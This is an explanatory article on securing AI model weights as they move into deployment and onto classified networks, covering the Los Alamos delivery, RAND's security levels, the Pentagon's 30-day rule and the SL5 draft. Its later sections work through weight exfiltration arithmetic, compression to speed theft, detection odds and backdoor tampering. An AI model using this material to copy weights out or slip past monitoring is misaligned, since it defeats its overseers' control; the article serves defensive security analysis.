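# Security of moving AI models from development into deployment and onto closed networks

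## How a model gets from the developer to a closed network

A trained AI model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. Training adjusts these billions or trillions of weights until the model answers well, and they then stay fixed unless somebody trains the model further. Anyone who has the file can run the model, and can also retrain it to remove the refusals and other safeguards that the developer built in. Deployment means moving the file from the machines that produced it to the machines that perform inference, which means running the model to answer users' requests.

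For a public chatbot, the developer usually owns or rents both the machines used for development and those used for deployment. Governments often need a different arrangement. A weapons laboratory cannot let its staff type secrets into a commercial website, so it wants the model inside a closed network, such as a classified military network. A closed network has either no connection to the outside, which is called an air gap, or only a few tightly controlled connections. To put a model on one, the developer has to copy the model, convert it, pass it to other people and give up some or all of its ability to see what happens afterwards. The United States has said more in public about this than other countries have, and most of the known rules and cases are American.

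### The path of the file

Developers say little in public about how they prepare a model for a classified site, but the order of the engineering steps is publicly known. The example here is a model with one trillion weights (usually called parameters when counting them), which keeps the arithmetic simple.

Training software periodically saves the state of the run in files called checkpoints. A checkpoint contains the weights and the running statistics that the training algorithm needs to resume, and these statistics can make the file several times larger than the weights alone. The developer tests and approves the final checkpoint. It is kept in the training cluster's storage, where researchers and infrastructure engineers can access it. Proposals to lock the weights in an isolated enclave apply from this point, before anyone has copied them.

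Release engineers then strip out the training statistics and write a release copy. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, a model with one trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes. The engineers also compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. Testers and each data centre that will serve the model get their own copies. RAND (2024), a report on the theft of weights from an American policy research organization, lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among the openings that attackers use.

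Most models then go through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run. In a common 8-bit scheme, the software divides the largest absolute value in each small block of weights by 127 to get a scale *s*. It replaces every weight *w* in the block with *q*, the whole number nearest to *w*/*s*, and at run time the machine uses *s* × *q* instead of *w*. If the largest absolute value in a block is 0.635, then *s* is 0.005, and a weight of 0.1234 is stored as 25 and used as 0.125. The trillion-parameter file shrinks to 1 terabyte, plus a little for the scales. The developer's inference team usually does this work, sometimes with engineers from the cloud provider or the chip maker.

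Quantization matters for security because it rewrites almost the whole file. The hash of the release copy no longer applies, so somebody has to compute a new one. Rounding can also shift the model's behaviour slightly, so test results from the 16-bit version only partly apply. Quantization also gives an attacker a good opportunity to alter the weights unnoticed, because every number is supposed to change.

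The weights are useless without a serving stack, which is the software and machines that load them and answer requests. Nothing can be downloaded behind an air gap, so the package has to contain everything from the start, including drivers, configuration files and many open-source libraries written by people whom neither the developer nor the customer has met. RAND's list has separate entries for existing flaws in this machine-learning software and deliberate sabotage of its supply chain. The developer must also decide whether to include its safety stack, meaning the filters, classifiers and monitoring that it runs around the model on its own systems. Some of these depend on staff and servers that will not be moved to the closed network.

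Security staff at the developer sign and encrypt the result. To sign it, they use a private key to produce a code from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the file has not changed since it was signed. The signature does not detect earlier changes, so if somebody altered the model a week before signing, the altered version will still pass the check. Encryption makes the file unreadable without a key, which should be sent separately.

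The customer's security officers take charge of the next step, moving the model onto the closed network. The model can arrive on approved media, typically a registered drive that a cleared courier brings and a designated person on the receiving side scans and imports. As a rule, a drive that has touched a classified system becomes classified itself and is not returned. Portable hardware carries its own risks. For example, RAND mentions a USB cable, on sale for $180, that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The model can also arrive through a cross-domain gateway, which inspects data and passes approved items between networks with different levels of secrecy. Inspection works well on a message with fixed fields, but a filter can recognize almost nothing in a terabyte of weights, so the gateway can do little beyond checking the format and the signature. At 10 gigabits per second,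 transferring 1 terabyte takes a little over 13 minutes.

RAND treated the size of frontier models as helping the defender, since a copy of several terabytes is easier to notice or block than a stolen document. This is true for copies sent over a network link but much less so for copies carried on a drive, because a drive that fits in one hand can now hold several terabytes.

At the destination, the site's administrators check the signature, decrypt the file and load it. One accelerator chip has memory for a hundred to a few hundred gigabytes, so the serving stack splits the weights across many chips. In an ordinary machine, the weights sit unencrypted in memory, where an administrator with enough access can copy them. Some hardware is meant to prevent this: it blocks even the operator from reading the memory, and it can prove through attestation which software it is running.

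Then administrators and contractors connect the model to people and data by creating accounts, linking document stores and perhaps giving the model tools to act on other systems. From this point, the customer's secrets pass through the same machines as the developer's model, which until then was the main thing worth stealing.

Every update, whether a better model, a fix for a newly found weakness or a patched driver, must go through the same process of being packaged, signed, carried to the closed network and loaded. The US military aims to have new models on its classified networks within 30 days of public release, which would make these transfers routine.

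### Two routes, and the permission to run

In some cases, the developer gives a copy of the weights to a site that the customer or its contractor runs. In others, a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft runs the model in a classified region, a group of data centres that it has built separately from its commercial ones and staffed with security-cleared employees. Officials use the region over the government's own network, much as a business uses an ordinary cloud.

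| | Copy at the customer's site | Model in a provider's classified region |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the machines | The customer or its contractor | The cloud provider |
| Who could copy the weights from memory | The site's administrators | The provider's administrators |
| Who installs an update | The site, after a new delivery | The provider, once for all customers in the region |
| What the developer sees of use | Whatever the site chooses to report | Whatever the contract and secrecy rules let through |
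| Who can switch the model off | The site | The provider or the customer |

The developer appears only once in that table, as an observer. A developer that is also the cloud provider, as Google can be, keeps more control, and other developers can regain some by contract. But only the operator of the machines can physically copy or stop the model.

The US Defense Department assigns cloud services an impact level (IL) based on how sensitive the data is and how much damage its loss would do. IL2 is for public and other low-risk information, IL4 for controlled but unclassified information, IL5 for the most sensitive unclassified work, and IL6 for data classified up to Secret. (Levels 1 and 3 are no longer used.) Officials and suppliers also speak of IL7 for more highly classified networks. The level is evidence about the cloud service's buildings, staff and network separation, but it does not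 show that the model weights inside are the ones the developer tested.

Even with a grade, a US government system needs a formal approval, called an authority to operate, before it may run on an official network. The system's owner categorizes it by the harm that a failure would cause, then selects security controls from a standard catalogue and puts them in place. Assessors check the work, and a senior official reads their findings and decides whether to personally accept the remaining risk. The approval covers only the configuration that was assessed, so a major change requires repeating at least part of the assessment.

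The cloud route appeals to anyone in a hurry largely because a new system in an approved region inherits controls that assessors have already checked, including physical security, so its owner has to show only what is new. A site that builds its own installation has more to prove. On either route, an official still has to judge whether replacing one version of a model with the next is a major change. The update may look like swapping one data file for another, but the new version can behave quite differently from the old one.

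### The delivery to Los Alamos

The clearest public example of a hand-carried model comes from Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In January 2025, OpenAI said in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put o1 or a related reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. Los Alamos announced at the same time that Venado would move to a classified network.

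In *Inside OpenAI Enterprise*, a 2025 episode of the BG2 podcast, Sherwin Wu, who leads engineering for OpenAI's developer platform, described how the company installed its o3 model on the Venado supercomputer, which he called air-gapped. He said national security researchers could not send their questions to OpenAI's servers, so "we literally had to bring the weights of the model physically into their supercomputer." OpenAI's engineers had to make the model work on the laboratory's own hardware and networking, in rooms where people cannot bring phones or other electronics.

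Joshua Keating, a journalist who visited the laboratory in January 2026, reports in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with an armed escort and the weights in locked metal briefcases. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August that o3 was running on Venado on a classified network, and OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) confirmed in December that the company had deployed reasoning models there. Neither official announcement describes the delivery. The source for the claim that somebody carried the weights in by hand is therefore Wu, who speaks for the company that delivered them, and the source for the briefcases and guards is Vox.

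The order of events is less certain. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), published on 8 May, describes the machine as about to move to the classified network. The August announcement dates the move only to "earlier this year", and Vox puts it in August, after a period in which scientists used the model for general research. If Vox is right, the weights were installed before the machine moved to the classified network. In that case, the security check before the move had to cover the whole machine, which had been used for a year of open scientific work, as well as the contents of the briefcases.

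The term "air-gapped" also needs qualification here. Wu said that researchers at two other laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, connect to Venado remotely. The air gap therefore surrounds a closed network that reaches from New Mexico to California, and everyone with an account on that network is inside the gap.

The case belongs to the first route, though the customer is a private contractor. Triad National Security, which manages Los Alamos for the Department of Energy, received the file and holds it on the government's behalf. The Defense Department's impact levels do not govern such a site because the Energy Department approves its own systems.

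The move left OpenAI without much visibility into what the laboratory does with o3. Wu said that usage data stays in the laboratory's systems and that OpenAI relies on what the scientists choose to report. According to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*, the original plan was for OpenAI researchers with security clearances to review selected uses and advise on safety. That is compatible with Wu's account, but reviewing selected uses reveals far less than automatically monitoring every request.

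### Four harms

Developers have worried about theft of the weights longer than about any other harm. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's design, which he may be able to infer from the file, and machines to run it on. RAND estimated that running the model in 2024 cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A leak also can't be undone. RAND counts at least one and arguably two cases in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing press reports on Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Both leaks began with copies that the developer had given to outsiders. Meta had sent its model to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer. Neither company had guarded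 its file as a state would guard a secret, so the two cases are stronger evidence that leaks are permanent than that a classified site would leak.

Tampering threatens the customer more than the developer. An attacker who alters the weights or the serving stack can make the model give worse answers or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Assurance that no one has tampered with the model or its serving stack is usually called integrity. Every step that legitimately rewrites the model file, especially quantization, is also an opportunity to tamper with it.

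The customer's data can leak as well. Prompts, retrieved documents and logs pass through the serving stack, and if the customer trains the model further on secret material, the model can later reproduce parts of it. According to Vox, the model at Los Alamos has access to some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons. A leak can do damage even inside the closed network, because users have different permissions and the model may reveal the contents of one user's files to another who isn't permitted to see them.

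The last harm is that the developer loses the ability to watch, correct or withdraw the model. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a public chatbot can change it the same day, but for a copy behind an air gap it has to ask and wait for the next delivery. Users may also resist a correction or withdrawal. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised at how fast people became dependent on the new tool.

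Some protections against one of these harms make another worse. A live feed of usage data would let the developer spot misuse, but secrets could also leak through it. Sealing the network protects the customer's data but removes the developer's oversight. Much of the disagreement over how to handle the transfer comes from differences in which of the four harms people fear most.

### RAND's scale

The RAND report provides a common yardstick for theft. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and groups 38 attack vectors, or routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights, into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, using stolen credentials, breaking access controls and going around them. The other five are attacks specific to AI, access to hard-to-reach networks (including air-gapped ones),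 physical entry, supply chains, and human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planted employees. The list of vectors includes armed break-in, which helps justify the guards at Los Alamos.

RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation, and defined five security levels (SL) to match. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professionals looking for an easy target, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 the standard operations of leading state agencies, and SL5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. To decide which protections belong at which level, the team scored every attack vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, based on roughly how likely a single operation would be to succeed against an average technology company with basic defences. A protection against a given attack first appears at the lowest level whose matching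 attacker scores above 1 for that attack. Eight of the 38 vectors are feasible only for states.

The scores are rounded summaries of expert opinion. Experts largely agreed about weak attackers and ordinary hacking, but differed widely over state operations, physical entry and supply chains, which matter more to a classified site. RAND thinks the scores may be too low, because states keep their best methods secret. Each score also covers a single attempt, so it understates the danger from an enemy who keeps trying. If one operation has a 10 per cent chance of success, ten independent ones have a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

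RAND's report explicitly covers the theft of weights and leaves out their integrity, so a site could reach SL5 and still be running a model that somebody had altered. Its recommendations are for AI companies and assume a commercial product that customers reach online. A government laboratory that receives a copy of a model fits neither description, but it has to expect the most capable thieves on RAND's scale.

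## Why the US military wants new models on classified networks within 30 days

A site that expects such thieves has good reason to check every delivery slowly. The leaders of the US military think that delay is the greater danger. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put the latest AI models into use within 30 days of their public release. (The Defense Department has called itself the Department of War since President Trump rebranded it by executive order in 2025, though only Congress can change its legal name.)

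### The January memo

Hegseth gave the order in a six-page memo of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (Holland & Knight, 2026), a law firm's guide for defence contractors, lists it as one of three coordinated memos from that day.

The Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the department's central AI programmes, is responsible for meeting the deadline. It has to agree a delivery schedule with suppliers, and Hegseth made delivery within 30 days "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. A company that needs three months to prepare a government version may therefore lose a contract to one whose weaker model is ready in three weeks.

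Classified networks are involved because Hegseth wants to offer GenAI.mil, the department's website for commercial AI models, to three million military and civilian staff "at all classification levels". The rule itself does not mention classified networks.

Hegseth also told officials to clear "blockers" and asked for faster reciprocity between security approvals, in which one part of the department accepts an authority to operate that another part has already granted instead of repeating the whole assessment. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. It isn't entirely clear what Hegseth counts as a blocker. He wrote of "blockers to" a list of things that includes authorities to operate and "test and evaluation", which could mean obstacles to getting tests done. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding",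 which suggests that he sees the tests themselves as part of the problem.

The office must report every month on "deployment velocity" and cycle time for seven flagship projects, including GenAI.mil, and must rank a longer list of projects by speed and impact. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for their missions. The memo has no similar measure for security or for how thorough testing is, though its classified annex might.

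Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend, and Hegseth did not define it more narrowly.

### The case for speed

The argument for the deadline is that models improve quickly. Hegseth wrote that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times article from August 2026, reports that US experts estimate China is perhaps six months or less behind in developing the most advanced models. On that estimate, a US unit that waits six months for a new model receives it at about the time Chinese developers have an equally good one. The comparison is rough, because the Chinese military also needs time to install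 its models. However, an adversary with a false name and a credit card can start using a public American model on the day of its release.

The argument is strongest in cyber security. Anthropic's Mythos model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Senior officials at the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and fix weaknesses in the military's own systems. One recently departed official told The New York Times that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament". Using last year's model to draft travel orders wastes a little time, but someone who defends a network with it may miss a flaw that an attacker with this year's model can find.

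Installing models faster can also reduce one of the harms of an air gap, the loss of the ability to correct a model. A site that can install a new model in 30 days can install a repaired one just as fast, rather than running a version with known flaws for the half year that a slower update might take.

The other reason is to avoid depending on a single supplier. Anthropic was the only AI company approved for classified settings until late February 2026, when xAI, the developer of the Grok models, became the second, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later said that relying on one company was a mistake, regardless of one's opinion of Anthropic. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that he asked what would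 have happened if the department's only model had been one "that hadn't kept up with the frontier". He said the department needs several suppliers because the leading company changes every month, perhaps every week. He added that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. Lockheed Martin, a contractor, made a similar point, saying it expected little disruption from the ban on Anthropic because no part of its work relied on only one language model.

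These arguments support fast access for some users better than for others. The NSA was using Mythos "on an 'experimental' basis", with specialists in testing networks, and the case for giving such specialists early access does not yet justify giving it to three million people. The rule also would not have applied when Anthropic first offered Mythos, the model officials were most anxious to keep, because the 30-day deadline is counted from public release and Anthropic at first offered the model only to selected organizations.

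Besides age, missing connections to other software can make a government model less useful. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes at home with a personal subscription to Anthropic's Claude produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the missing connections in GenAI.mil, which did not let other software call its models, did not work inside an email inbox, and gave this user no way to build agents (AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps). A newer model would not fix these problems. Adding the connections might, but it would also give each model access to much more of the department's data.

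### Eight agreements and an early look

About five months after GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, the Department of War announced that eight companies would put their technology on its IL6 and IL7 networks. *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* lists SpaceX (which now supplies Grok), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department described all eight as frontier AI companies, but Nvidia mainly makes chips and several of the others sell cloud computing, so the list does not represent eight competing models. The department said it aimed to prevent "AI vendor lock" and give the forces long-term flexibility.

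After a company signs an agreement, its models still have to be deployed. *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (Federal News Network) noted that it was unclear when the models would be available on classified networks. On 30 June, Cameron Stanley, who heads the Chief Digital and AI Office, still described taking GenAI.mil to higher classification levels as something the department was looking at. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) quotes him but also cites Defense One as reporting that the platform already hosted technology from seven of the companies at IL6 and IL7. That claim probably refers to the agreements, since it is hard to reconcile with Stanley's remark or with ChatGPT's absence from even the unclassified platform at the time.

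A separate executive order, which Trump signed in June 2026, could give officials earlier access to developers' most capable models through a voluntary scheme. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes the clause, which offers the government access for up to 30 days before developers release a model "to other trusted partners". Officials had until 1 August to design the scheme, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order expressly does not create a licence requirement (*New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, from the law firm Wiley).

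Trump had dropped a stricter draft in May, after advisers persuaded him that its 90-day review would help Chinese competitors. By August, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports, the administration was telling the largest developers that it would review new models. It wanted to be sure nobody could use them to make biological weapons, break into classified systems or disrupt the networks that control nuclear weapons. The review exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download.

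If the military's own testers could use the preview, they would have up to 60 days with a model instead of 30, plus any time between its release to trusted partners and its release to the public. But the preview clause does not mention authorities to operate, and the reviewers want to know what hostile users could do with a model, while the official who approves a system has to decide whether a particular copy is safe to run on a particular network. The developer may also change the model after the preview, and will probably quantize it for the hardware on the classified network. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that a classified threshold determines which models the preview covers, so outsiders cannot see the criteria or judge how well they work.

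### How long the transfers have taken

ChatGPT's arrival on GenAI.mil is the delivery with the clearest dates. When the platform opened with Google's Gemini in December 2025, officials said that other models would soon follow. The department announced on 9 February 2026 that it would add ChatGPT. In mid-June, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported that the company expected an early July debut. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, together with Grok. That was 203 days after the February announcement. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* dates the underlying agreement to 2025, which would make the wait longer.

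The department's rule counts from a model's public release, but the 203 days count from an agreement, so they don't show that the department broke the rule. A first delivery also involves work that later updates can skip, including the contract and the initial accreditation. Still, this was an IL5 system for unclassified work, which should be easier to deliver than a classified one. OpenAI's forecast, made only a few weeks before the expected date, was also wrong by almost two months. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) attributes the launch date to "months of security testing".

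In the fastest reported transfer, the department integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release, an unnamed official recently told The New York Times. The official is the only source for this claim, the article does not identify the network, and "integrated" could mean anything from a first test connection to general use. Four days is plausible if the network was GenAI.mil, where Gemini had been running since December, because Google would then have been updating a service that assessors had already approved. The half-year and four-day figures can both be right if new suppliers need much longer than established ones.

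Neither figure is known to come from a classified network. Michael's remark about newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok concerned Maven Smart System, an intelligence platform that Palantir operates for the military, but he did not say how old those versions were when they arrived. The Energy Department's installation of OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos offers a rough comparison. OpenAI released the model in April 2025, and the laboratory confirmed its use on a classified network in August, so the transfer could have taken up to four months.

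The department has taken longer to remove a model than it planned. On 27 February 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over the terms of use, Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Claude, which had been on classified systems longer than any rival. Federal News Network reported that Michael was "pretty confident" of meeting the deadline without major disruption. In August, officials told The New York Times that close to 100 per cent of the military systems that had used Claude had replaced it. On 10 September, two weeks after the deadline, Michael put the figure at about 90 per cent and expected to finish by the end of the month. His figure may be lower because the officials were counting different things.

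On 5 October, an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* carries the BBC's report, and MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* has the same confirmation from a department spokesperson. Replacing Anthropic's products had taken 220 days, 39 more than Hegseth allowed.

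Even this account is disputed. Michael said in September that all the work on Maven had moved to other models "months ago". The BBC's sources, who include former officials and contractors, said the department was still using Claude in the week before the announcement, and several said its use for intelligence work included Maven. Michael was defending a policy he helped run, while many of the sources were anonymous and some of them may have preferred Claude. The public evidence does not show who is right about Maven.

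The 220 days are also a poor measure of technical difficulty. The United States went to war with Iran the day after Hegseth set the deadline, and analysts were relying on Claude for that war. The NSA had permission to keep experimenting with Mythos. In July the Air Force ordered contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, but within a month told them to wait while the courts considered the case. The department might have finished much sooner with willing users and without a war or a lawsuit.

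But the engineering was part of the delay. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the time taken shows "these things are not just plug and play". The weights are one file, but the department had surrounded them with data connections, instructions written for one model's behaviour, and working routines that analysts trusted, all of which need checking when the model changes. Hegseth's memo addresses this by requiring new systems to use standard interfaces, so that others can replace a component without the original contractor's help. The requirement will take time to reach existing systems. For now, the Claude case supports Michael's warning about relying on one supplier more strongly than it supports a 30-day target.

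### What a reused approval can miss

How much security the department loses by moving faster depends on how it now spends the waiting time. If most of that time goes to paperwork, the department can cut it with little loss of security. Stanley takes roughly this view of at least part of the process, saying that generative AI could do many of the compliance tasks for which people now "type out massive pages of documents every time". Edwards reports that the department is trying out AI agents on some of the work behind an authority to operate. But if testers spend the time looking for faults, they will find fewer in a shorter wait. Tucker's report of months of security testing suggests that testing accounted for a good part of ChatGPT's delay.

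Reciprocity saves time on both. Suppose one command has approved a chatbot in a cloud region for drafting unclassified documents, and a second command accepts that approval. The second command can reasonably rely on the findings about the cloud region, which do not depend on who uses the chatbot. But if it then connects the chatbot to a database of suspected targets and lets the chatbot send messages, it creates risks that the first command's assessors had no reason to examine. The second command still has to check its users' permissions, its data and the new tools. The same applies when a new version of a model runs under the old version's approval.

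Using several suppliers adds to the work of installing new models quickly. If three suppliers each release a new model every two months, and the department installs every one on its IL5, IL6 and IL7 networks, it has to do 54 installations a year, or about one a week. Each supplier also brings its own staff, software libraries and delivery route, all of which somebody has to monitor. With a single supplier, the department would have 18 installations a year to check, but it would again depend on one company.

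The department replies that waiting has risks too, and that an enemy will not wait. An official told Vincent that it was moving "at wartime speed" so that it could deploy capabilities "faster than our adversaries can adapt". The department can also point to ChatGPT, which it held back for months of testing while its own secretary was demanding speed. A deadline that can be extended when testers need longer is less dangerous than the memo's language suggests, but the public does not know whether the department would extend it for a classified network during a war.

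Hegseth's memo also proposes finding problems in use, by giving operators new systems, collecting their feedback "within days not years" and sending out improvements quickly. Commercial software companies work this way, and it is good for finding faults that users notice, such as wrong answers or a tool that keeps failing. But users would not notice that someone had copied the weights, and they would not notice a backdoor until somebody triggered it.

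## The case for isolating the weights before they are copied anywhere

Users are unlikely to notice a theft of the weights, and nobody can reverse one. Some security specialists therefore argue that, before the first copy leaves, developers should keep the weights of their most capable models where only a few people and machines can reach them. They also think developers should start preparing now, because secure buildings and suitable chips take years to arrange.

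*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a preliminary draft (version 0.1) from March, is the fullest statement of this view. SL5 is the highest security level on RAND's scale. Thiergart, Tzfati and their colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025. Engineers from AI laboratories, government security specialists and data-centre operators contributed. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though being listed does not imply agreement with the whole document.

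The draft is a private proposal that no regulator enforces. It is meant to supplement the catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which federal agencies already use. An agenda from NIST (2026) for a workshop on AI data-centre security lists a talk by Lisa Thiergart on the SL5 draft, which gives the idea a hearing in government but not an endorsement.

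### The adversary and the dates

Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 specialists whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. They would spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, using access their state had built up over decades.

The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's page at its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, gives a range of three to six months. Both figures apply to a company that has already built the rooms, ordered the chips and trained the staff, so this first version of the standard concentrates on work that takes years. A company could operate much as before until it activated SL5.

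The drafters mainly have in mind a laboratory close to fully automated AI research, where models build their successors. At that stage, they argue, a model is worth more to its developer for internal research than as a product for outsiders. If they are right, the developer would give up less by isolating the model than it would today, because a model with few outside users needs few outside connections.

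The protection may come too late for that case. The drafters note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive said in January 2026 that AI might be one or two years from building its next generation by itself. The institute concedes that, on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive after automated research does. Activating SL5 also cannot retrieve copies made earlier. A developer that isolates a model months after sending it to testers and data centres has to hope that none of those copies leaked.

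### A closed network with a smaller one inside it

The draft's outer layer is an air-gapped network for developing, training and internally using the protected models. It can cover several sites, such as a data centre in one state and an office in San Francisco. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's device does not expose the data. This follows the NSA's Rule of Two.

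Every machine and desk with access to the network must be in a "Red Zone", a space that follows the US intelligence agencies' building rules for secret work. A Red Zone has continuous walls, interlocking doors that control access, and shielding against radio signals. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, a camera or a microphone.

The weight enclaves are inside this network. Each enclave holds the weights of the models the company has chosen to protect and every system that must read them directly. These systems include those used for training, inference, and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. Each enclave occupies a single building, and no network link may connect two enclaves directly.

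Only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave. Because a program running next to the weights might copy them, programmers also may not code interactively there, typing commands and seeing the results at once. An engineer who wants to try a faster way of running the model can write and test her program on the outer network with a less sensitive model. To run it on the protected weights, she has to submit it for testing and signing, wait for approval, and read the results once they come back out of the enclave.

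The outer network has looser controls. The protected models can design experiments and have them run there, on confined machines with few privileges, without full human review of every line of code. Most researchers would spend their day on this network, querying a model whose weights they cannot access.

A hardware limit caps how much data can leave an enclave over the network, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. This is a problem for developers that train one model across several data centres, because the sites normally exchange updates constantly. One speculative suggestion is that some kinds of training might manage with one exchange a day by courier. One terabyte delivered daily on a drive is as much data as a link carries at 93 megabits per second. The delay is therefore a bigger difficulty than the volume, since each site would train for a day without updates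 from the others.

### Who may touch the weights

The standard sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access (SenL-1) to custodian of the weights (SenL-5). All staff complete a private version of the long disclosure form that the US government uses for security clearances. For the top two levels, investigators also interview the candidate and referees. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts, those at SenL-4 must give notice of travel, and custodians accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

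Sensitive operations need approval from two people, which is called dual authorization. For operations on the weights, at least one of them must be a custodian. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person's part works alone. A foreign intelligence service that recruits one employee would then still need a second to carry out these operations.

The adversary could still recruit both people. When a company vets its staff, it can check only sources that the law opens to private employers, which exclude much of what a government investigator sees. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting may not be good enough for the adversary they describe, and that companies may need government help or new legal powers.

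### What a cap on outgoing data achieves

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed the cap on uploads in 2024 in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Like RAND, he started from the size of the weights. By capping uploads, a defender can control how long it takes to send a terabyte.

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Copying it out over a link that carries 1 megabit (1 million bits) per second takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. At 1 gigabit per second, it takes about 2.2 hours. The slower link is still quite useful for ordinary work, because text is small. At 4 bytes per token, it carries about 31,000 tokens per second.

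| Size of the file | Time to leave at 1 megabit per second | Time to leave at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 93 days | 2.2 hours |
| 250 gigabytes (after fourfold compression) | 23 days | 33 minutes |

Hardware enforces the limit on outgoing data, so it holds even if an attacker has taken over the computers behind it and nobody has noticed. Most other defences depend on somebody noticing the attack in time. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives the example of a single cable that passes 100 gigabytes a day. An attacker with full control of the chip still cannot take more than that in a day, so a terabyte would take ten days.

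The delay is most valuable when the defender is also monitoring for theft. If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of catching the thief each day, the chance that the theft goes unnoticed for *T* days is (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a 2 per cent daily chance of detection, a thief who needs 93 days succeeds about 15 per cent of the time. Compressing the weights fourfold cuts the time needed to 23 days and raises the chance of success to about 63 per cent.

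Compression could go well beyond fourfold. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports a range of 16 to 100 times. A thief can accept more compression than a business would, because he can repair some of the damage afterwards by retraining. The tests of model quality after compression used small models, and the top of the range is an extrapolation to larger ones, so 100 times is much less certain than 16. But even sixteenfold compression would reduce the 2-terabyte release copy of a trillion-weight model to 125 gigabytes, which a 1-megabit-per-second link can transfer in under 12 days. To get back to 93 days, the defender would have to lower the cap to 125 kilobits per second, which leaves room for about 3,900 tokens a second.

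The lowest workable cap depends on how much output the users need. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the protected models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and say that a company needs other controls where this is false. The assumption probably holds for a laboratory's own staff. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of 500 words a day. At that rate, a 1-megabit link could serve about 400,000 people if they spread their requests evenly over day and night.

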